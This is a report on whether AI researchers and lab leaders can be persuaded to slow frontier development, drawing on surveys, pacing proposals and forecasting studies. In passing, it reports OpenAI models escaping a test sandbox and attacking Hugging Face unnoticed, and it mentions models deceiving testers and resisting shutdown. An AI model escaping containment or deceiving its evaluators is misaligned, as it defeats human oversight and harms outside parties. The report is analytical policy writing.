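# Can AI researchers and lab leaders be persuaded to slow or stop? The evidence

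## What slowing down would mean, and who would have to agree

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Since at least 2023, critics have asked them to slow down or stop, mostly because they fear that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than humans. These requests long came from outside the industry, but in July 2026 more than a thousand frontier-lab employees signed a statement asking for the means to slow down, and in September chief executives began to say publicly that development should slow.

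People mean very different things by "slowing" AI. Whether the people who build it can be persuaded to slow it, and whether persuading them would achieve more than changing the laws they work under, depends on which meaning is used.

### Why speed became a worry

Training a frontier model begins with pretraining, a long and expensive stage in which developers feed a neural network a very large amount of data and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts the data slightly better each time. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the product as "grown more than designed", and adds in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Developers therefore learn what a model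 can do, and how it behaves, largely by training it and observing the result.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work of designing and training their successors. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company has not reached this point. But AI already does part of this work. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the effort of AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) at 3.1 working days for every day its human researchers worked in mid-August. Neither figure measures how much faster research goes. Lines of code measure quantity, and a process moves only as fast as its slowest part. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck.

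Even a partial loop changes the argument for slowing down. If AI speeds up capabilities work while safety research, outside testing and legislation continue at the same pace, each new generation of models arrives with less preparation than the last. Some researchers hope that automated researchers will also solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to follow human intentions and values. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that many safety experts doubt alignment would keep up. One reason for doubt, according to Pachocki, is that OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their written reasoning, and that method is becoming less reliable as the models improve.

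Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates the acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He says there is now plenty to study, and that an extra year or two would allow real safety work. His claim about 2023 is open to doubt, since a pause would have hurt his company, but his claim about 2026 is harder to dismiss because models now misbehave in ways that researchers can examine.

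### Pacing, pausing and stopping

Pacing means deliberately developing AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping. A pause halts some defined work, such as training larger models, for a set time or until a condition is met. A stop ends the development of more capable AI indefinitely, by choice or by law.

Pacing is the loosest of these terms. Amodei uses it to mean that training and technical progress continue, but companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing more strictly, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. A company could test its models more thoroughly, and so pace in Amodei's sense, without much changing when those AIs are developed.

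The same group proposes that the government could pause training by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The group sees this as a stopgap until rules exist under which training can resume. Favaro and Clark point out that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

The clearest call for a stop is the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This is formally a conditional pause, but it works as a stop because nobody can say when, or whether, the conditions would be met.

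People who agree that AI is moving too fast disagree sharply over whether to slow it, pause it or stop it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down but in the same passage calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". A day later Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. A headline that a lab leader "backs a slowdown" therefore doesn't mean that the leader would support a pause.

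The choice of which activity to slow matters just as much. Public release is the activity outsiders see. Holding a model back protects people from its misuse but does little to slow research, because the company can still use the model in-house to build the next one.

A limit on internal use would directly target self-improvement. One AI Futures Project proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only some months after it finished training, perhaps nine. The public might then get a model before its makers could use it for research. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), proposed a blunter version in which the lab with the top-ranked model must not use it for its own frontier work, while everyone else gets access. Howard does not want self-improvement slowed, and made the proposal as a challenge to people who say they do.

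Slowing training delays the model itself, but a lab does several kinds of training at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while other research continued. When it later restricted work on one class of model, extra work on other models offset about 85% of the drop in computing power.

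### Who decides

Researchers do the work and can argue inside the company, refuse a task or leave, but few of them control the budget or the launch date. Executives control both, and boards can overrule or replace executives. So it matters somewhat that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expects unaligned superintelligence to end in permanent loss of control, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in 2026.

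Investors pay for the chips and factor delay into valuations, though they don't vote on training runs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so the interest in speed extends far beyond the labs' shareholders.

Only a government can bind every lab in a country at once. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace their work, with little preparation. Companies that want to agree on limits among themselves may also need government help, because some forms of coordination are, as Amodei notes, legally challenging. Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back. However, governments are slow, as Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. American rules also don't bind labs in other countries,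 which is why the debate over slowing down also involves China.

How many of these people must agree depends on the kind of slowdown. A unilateral slowdown, in which one company slows whatever its rivals do, needs only that company's leadership to agree. A conditional commitment, in which a company promises to slow if others do, also needs the rivals' agreement and a way to check that they comply. Anthropic has made a promise of this kind, saying it expects that it would slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Checking is hard because, as Favaro and Clark observe, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. They add that anyone who carried on in secret could take the lead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable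 pacing across the frontier" rather than the ad hoc decisions it has made so far.

### From a changed mind to a later date

For persuasion to slow AI, several things have to happen in order. An argument or event changes what someone believes, and that person says they want to slow down or stop. They then act on that preference at some sacrifice, their action changes a company's decision, and the decision delays dangerous capabilities. Any of these steps can happen without leading to the next.

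Nora, a hypothetical researcher, trains models at a hypothetical lab called Halden. After reading about a model that deceived its testers, she raises her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 15%. She may still want Halden to go at full speed because she trusts its rivals less. Even if she comes to want a slower pace and says so in a survey, she might keep training models. If she resigns, Halden could hire a replacement within a month.

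Now suppose that her resignation shakes the executives and they postpone Halden's next model by three months, from June to September. A rival was due to reach the same dangerous capability in August, so the world gets it only two months later than it otherwise would have. If the rival had already been ahead of Halden, the postponement would not have delayed the capability's arrival at all.

If one company delays its work and rivals keep to their schedules, AI progress worldwide is delayed by the length of that delay or by the company's lead over the next developer, whichever is shorter. Real leads are short. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But rivals might speed up if they see an opening.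 They might also slow down, because followers learn from the leader's models and sometimes steal from them. The AI Futures Project expects a domestic American slowdown to hold China back for that reason.

The evidence for each link differs in strength, mainly because people risk more by giving some kinds of evidence than others. Anonymous survey respondents don't need to please an employer, but they also never face the consequences of their answers. Signing a public statement is slightly riskier, and how much riskier depends on who else has signed. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), so their employees take little risk by signing it too. The statement also asks the US government to support the development of tools for pacing, but it doesn't commit any lab to slowing down.

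A resignation is much stronger evidence of conviction than a signature, because the person gives up salary, perhaps shares, and a place at the centre of the field. But people leave jobs for several reasons at once, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Nor does a resignation necessarily mean that any model will be delayed, however sincere the person is.

A delayed training run sets back the company itself, and it is the only one of these acts that directly affects dates. But training runs also slip because chips arrive late or code breaks, and outsiders usually learn the reason from the company. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed its next model, a delay its chief executive had disclosed in an essay. A delay is most convincing when the original date was public and someone outside the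 company can confirm why it moved.

### Worried already, and racing anyway

Developers may already be convinced of the danger, though the discussion so far assumes they are not. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists some of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has put the chance of AI catastrophe as high as 20%. Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Their companies still build frontier models. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace, but meanwhile he steers OpenAI's research towards self-improvement as the only way to remain at the frontier.

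The alternative explanation for inaction is that competition holds back people who are already worried. The July signatories themselves say that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow alone. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose each lab values the outcome at 3 if both slow, 1 if both race, 4 if it races while the other slows, and 0 if it slows while the other races. Each lab then does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. If these values already account for the danger, further warnings won't change what the labs do, and only a law or an enforceable agreement will.

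But the numbers depend on what each leader believes. A leader who became convinced that the winner of the race would lose control of the AI it built might value racing alone at 2, below the 3 for slowing together. That leader would now do best to slow if the rival slows, but still to race if the rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The players lack a way to trust each other, and Anthropic's conditional promise roughly fits this position. An even more frightened leader would slow down whatever the rival did.

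An executive who says that competition forces the pace is reporting an incentive, but also a judgement about how bad it would be to win. The claim is also convenient, because it lets a company voice alarm and keep selling. How far to believe it depends on whether labs slow down when they would lose little by doing so, and whether they slow down once rivals or a government have met their stated conditions.

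## What AI researchers believe about the risks and the pace

A few well-known lab leaders put the chance of disaster at 10% or 25%. The best evidence of what the thousands of other AI researchers believe comes from surveys. In one large survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. In another, only 3% named such an outcome as their main worry. These results differ mostly because the surveys asked different questions. A harder problem in interpreting them is that most respondents don't work at frontier labs.

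### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the last two rounds. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at two conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 who had published at five conferences or in one journal. It paid participants, and 2,778 (15%) responded.

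One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100 percentage points of probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median answer for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

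Each respondent also answered one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of those who saw the broadest version, 47% put the chance that future AI advances would cause this at 10% or more. The share was 41% when the question was limited to the next 100 years, and 51% when it covered only catastrophes that result from people's inability to control AI.

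Those answers are inconsistent. The median estimate was 10% for a catastrophe from loss of control and 5% for AI destroying humanity by any means, but the first can't be more probable than the second because it is one of the ways the second could happen. Different people, chosen at random, answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. People probably find a disaster easier to imagine when the question includes a cause. The percentages are best read as rough expressions of worry.

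The median probability given to the "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in all three surveys, but the share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

More surprisingly, respondents in 2023 expected powerful AI sooner than those in 2022 but thought the worst outcome less likely. In that period, OpenAI released ChatGPT and many researchers signed public letters about AI risk. The date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047. The mean probability they gave the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 2022 sample was much smaller, so the fall may be partly noise. Still, it is a reason to doubt that shorter timelines alone will persuade researchers to slow down.

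These findings are now dated, because the 2023 respondents answered before AI wrote most of the code at a company like Anthropic. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but its account of the method lists the results only as "coming soon".

### How a mean of 14% and a median of 5% can both be right

In the 2022 answers, the mean for the "extremely bad" outcome was 14% and the median was 5%. For example, if ten hypothetical researchers put the risk at 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 80%, the mean is 14% and the median, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. Without the 80% answer, the mean falls to 6.7% and the median stays at 5%.

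A writer can make the field look much more or less alarmed without misquoting anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives researchers' mean estimate of "extinction risk within 100 years" as 14.4%. The median answer was 5%, and the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which a person might consider much more likely than extinction.

Neither average helps much in predicting who would stop work. In the invented group, the researcher at 80% might resign tomorrow, while the four at 3% or below have little reason to. A campaign that needs a few senior people to leave depends on those at the high end of the range, while one that needs most of a lab's staff has to persuade people near the median.

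### What the critics object to

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics noted that AI Impacts has received funding from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

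Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the question with five outcomes but not to the three extinction questions, which refer only to "future AI advances" and got answers at least as high. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, since respondents gave higher estimates when a question named a mechanism. On funding, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. Her reply concerns her own fairness, but readers can judge the survey's wording for themselves because the full questions are public.

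Non-response is a bigger concern, since 85% of the people invited in 2023 didn't take part. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results would exaggerate the field's worry. Answers from the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk show how much self-selection might matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean answer to a lightly adapted version of the broad extinction question was 50.5% before the event. The mean among the AI Impacts respondents was 16.2%. The audience also answered more than two years later, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

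AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a good case that nothing so drastic happened in its own survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. The most persuasive evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have joined out of concern about AI risk.

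Some bias may be in the opposite direction. After the 2024 wave, twelve people explained why they had declined to take part, and two wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common that motive is. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the email and leave junior ones to answer, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of the worst outcome.

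People may also be bad at expressing small risks in percentages. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates estimated existential risk from AI to be nearly a million times lower if they were first shown examples of rare events and their odds. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who means one in a million would enter 0 or 1, and has no obvious reason to enter 5. This makes it unlikely that thousands of researchers meant "practically zero", but a survey of opinion could hardly settle whether 5% is anywhere near the truth.

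### What worries researchers most

A larger survey by University College London (UCL) took a different approach. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 AI preprint authors and received 4,260 usable responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the usable responses come to about 4% of the people invited.

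O'Donovan and colleagues' central question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The team calls these results a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks.

The result is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because the same people could have given both sets of answers. A researcher who is certain that AI will flood the internet with fake videos, and who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, may well name the fake videos when allowed only one worry. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities, with 86% saying that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario on the list.

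The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate category, with 4.0%. The team put the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under "safety", which had 1.6%. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or beats people at most tasks.) Together with the categories for advanced AI and disempowerment, these total at most 12%, since one answer could count in up to three categories. Combining categories raises the figures for other worries too, and the various forms of misuse reach nearly 25%. Loss of control is therefore the chief worry of a minority, though a larger one than the 3% figure suggests.

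The UCL respondents were also much more positive about AI than the public. Only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of British adults. Researchers who are positive about AI may still think its risks are high. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, described by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Researchers with that view can accept warnings about AI's dangers and still want to continue.

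### Why experts disagree

Severin Field tried to find out what separates the worried from the unworried. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.)

Opinions fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may resist control. Those who saw AI as a tool also wanted AGI sooner. The two groups disagree largely about what kind of thing AI will be, so researchers in the first have little reason to respond to warnings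 that assume the second view.

Many respondents didn't know the standard arguments. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Some 63% had never heard the term or knew it only by name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Similarly, 58% knew at most the name of scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

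Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit the reverse, in which people who are already worried read the safety literature. The links are also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that others overstate the risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Respondents also read short texts about AI risk, which had no clear effect on their views.

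Although 43% of the sample thought that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77%, including some of the sceptics, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. But this is easy to agree with, since it doesn't require anyone to do anything differently.

### Do researchers want to go slower?

Several surveys have included direct questions about speed, which are useful because risk estimates don't show what researchers want done. Tech Brew (2025) reported the UCL team's result on speed.

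| Survey | Question | Less speed | More speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make you most optimistic for humanity? | 5% much slower, 30% somewhat slower | 23% somewhat faster, 16% much faster |
| UCL, mid-2024 (Tech Brew) | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? | about 40% no | 29% yes |
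| Field, published 2025 | When should we build AGI? | 42% eventually but not soon, 7% never | 28% soon, 23% as fast as possible |

The AI Impacts question is the most revealing because respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the usual reason for racing, since no rival could gain from a slowdown. Even so, only 35% preferred slower progress, slightly fewer than preferred faster progress, and 27% preferred the current speed. Most of these researchers apparently would not have chosen even a perfectly enforced global slowdown in October 2023, so competition was not the only obstacle to one at that time.

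The UCL figure looks more favourable to slowing, but the wording makes it easier to say no, because even a person who is happy with the current pace can reject "as quickly as possible". Field's respondents gave their views only on when to build a system better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and some of them may want rapid progress on everything short of that. An AAAI survey of 475 members, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, found that 77% put designing AI with an "acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly, though few people would vote against something described as acceptable.

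In the UCL data, researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The two answers needn't come from the same people, but a campaigner who convinces a sceptic that AGI is coming may make that person enthusiastic about building it.

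Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That would be a large rise from 35% in 2023 if the two surveys put similar questions to similar researchers, and a plausible one given how far AI has come. But a different mailing list or a differently worded question could produce much of the same rise, so the result alone can't establish that researchers have changed their minds. A real shift would bring them closer to the American public, nearly two thirds of whom thought AI was developing too quickly in an AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

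### What nobody has asked the labs' staff

Most of the people in these surveys couldn't slow the development of a frontier model even if they wanted to. In the UCL sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Two thirds of Field's respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry, a category that includes any company that employs machine-learning engineers.

Weak evidence suggests that company researchers are less worried about AI. In the UCL survey, they were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. In Field's survey, 36% of industry respondents wanted more powerful AI as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics, but fewer than twenty respondents were from industry. AI Impacts found a median risk estimate of at least 5% in both industry and academia. These results can't safely be generalized to frontier labs, where staff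 work with models that outsiders haven't seen and some took the job because they feared what AI might do.

Expert panels that include people from industry don't fill the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* draws on a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. In April and May 2026, its members gave timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario and assessed AI's overall impact on the US over the next 20 years. These forecasts don't show whether the members want rapid progress.

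The closest evidence to direct testimony is the statement that lab employees signed in July 2026. According to the statement, the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and there is a real risk that capabilities will then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. If that view is common inside the labs, surveys of academics probably understate how urgent the question of pace feels to lab employees. That urgency could make them want to slow down, or want their own company to automate AI research first.

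No one appears to have published a poll of frontier-lab staff on whether to slow down. The 1,171 names on *Pacing the Frontier* are a poor substitute, because nobody knows how many employees read the statement and decided against signing. An anonymous survey of everyone at a lab would also count those who declined to sign.

Such a survey would need new questions, because existing ones cover what researchers fear and how fast they want AI development to go, but not what they would do themselves. To learn whether Nora, the hypothetical researcher at Halden, would stop, someone would have to ask her what she would do if Halden's rivals carried on, what she would do if they stopped too, and how much pay she would give up.

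*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests surveying researchers at frontier labs about a conditional walkout, in which those who pledge leave work only once a trigger condition is met. The suggested labs include Alibaba and DeepSeek in China as well as the leading American companies. The answers could help distinguish researchers who would slow down if not for competition from those who don't want to slow down at all. They would probably still overstate the number who would walk out, since a hypothetical pledge in a questionnaire doesn't commit anyone to doing so.

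## What changes a researcher's mind

Surveys of different people in different years can't show why anyone's opinion changed. That requires questioning the same researchers before and after they hear an argument or experience an event. The few studies that come close suggest that a good conversation often leaves an impression but seldom changes what a researcher does, and that months of organised debate barely change the views of people who already disagree. The best-known changes of mind came after events, usually the arrival of models far more capable than the person had expected.

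### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Nearly all had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and about two thirds worked only in academia. The invitation didn't mention AI safety. Few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people.

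Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. About 55 people accepted it at some point in the conversation and 40 never did. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off, which 55 accepted and 36 did not. Acceptance often wavered, and at least 18 people both accepted and rejected the first argument in the same interview.

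The same objections kept coming up: engineers would solve the problem in the ordinary course of their work, testing would catch it before release, nobody would give an AI such a badly designed objective, people would be watching it anyway, and society already copes with humans' conflicting goals. These are mostly predictions about how engineers and institutions will behave, so stating the original argument more clearly doesn't answer them, but a system that got past its testers would.

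Five or six months later, Gates sent follow-up questions to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for one conversation, but both were yes-or-no questions, so we can't tell from the answers which way beliefs moved or what the new actions were. People who had never accepted the first argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it.

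Stated interest was a poor predictor of action. In the interviews, 13 people said they might be interested in working on alignment, usually if given a specific research question or an incentive. None later reported doing anything new. The 12 who did act may only have added a safety project to their existing work, since Gates had asked about taking up alignment research, not about slowing AI down.

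### What researchers like to read

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports how about 28 randomly selected authors from leading conferences rated eight introductory texts and talks. They used a seven-point scale for how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. The favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. An essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, both popular among effective altruists, ranked near the bottom, with Carlsmith's talk last. Participants disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. They wanted to see empirical evidence and to hear from AI researchers.

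Readers who commented on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* found a serious problem with using its results as practical advice for campaigners. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, whereas Carlsmith's talk is almost entirely about these subjects. Researchers may have preferred the safety writing that left out the disputed claim. The study also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Another commenter suspected that each author's standing in the field drove the ratings, and suggested repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status seemed important but doubted there would be the time or money to test it.

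### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute held a much longer test, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Rose Hadshar explains that because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting one another's forecasts and gave prizes for well-argued reasons. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

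Four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if people weigh evidence impartially, but less so if they look for confirmation of what they already think, especially on questions where no result will prove them wrong. Some participants blamed tiredness by the time the two groups met, having to argue in comment threads, and the stubbornness encouraged by belonging to a team.

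A follow-up in April and May 2023 dealt with several of these complaints. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, to spend eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement, partly in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's case well. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants attributed even these changes to something other than the arguments.

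The two groups largely agreed about what AI would be able to do. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned participants' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the example of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Assumptions this general are hard to change in eight weeks.

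The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. One of the best test questions the groups found was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. That figure averages over both possible answers, so a "yes" might move sceptics further. Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their views, which suggests that opinions on AI risk may shift in clusters.

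Most of the sceptics were forecasters, not AI researchers, and staff at the project's funder helped choose the concerned group, so the result may not apply to a lab. The result isn't unusual for science, though. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about similar joint projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

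The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the tournament's first 38 questions with known answers and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But forecasters' accuracy on these short-run questions was almost unrelated to their views of long-run risk, so the results don't support either side's view of that risk.

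Seeing more capable AI may not persuade many sceptics who doubt that such AI would be dangerous. When superforecasters were asked after a forecasting tournament to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to only 1%.

Newcomers to the subject of AI risk are easier to persuade than experts. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction, then took questions and counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the mean estimate of the risk rose by about six percentage points. Nine of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts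 raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Soares co-wrote the study, and the second survey took place at the event, so the effect could have worn off within days.

Few people in that audience built AI for a living. In Field's study, the closest recent test on AI researchers, short texts had no clear effect. Campaigners who hope to reach frontier-lab staff are therefore relying on evidence from academics, forecasters and people who go to book talks.

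### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach was the kind of demonstration that sceptics had said they wanted. OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees hadn't directed this and didn't know about it for several days. Because the models escaped during testing, the breach bears directly on an objection that Gates kept hearing in 2022, that developers would catch problems in testing.

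Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that anyone who felt no fear or awe at the Hugging Face breach wasn't yet taking it seriously enough, and that loss of control was no longer entirely theoretical. But he concluded, in remarks relayed by IT之家's *奥尔特曼谈OpenAI模型入侵Hugging Face* (2026), that no single person or company should hold too much AI power and that spreading the technology widely would help more people build defences. OpenAI could act on that conclusion without slowing its training. About a week later, according to Begeek's *OpenAI veut aller vite... mais pas trop vite avec l'IA* (2026), he said it might be necessary to pace AI development so that society could become more resilient to each new level of capability. In mid-August, OpenAI said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training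 to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

This is good evidence that an event can push a lab leader towards slowing down, but weaker evidence that it changed what Altman believed. He had already signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The breach made that danger his company's problem and probably made it feel closer to him.

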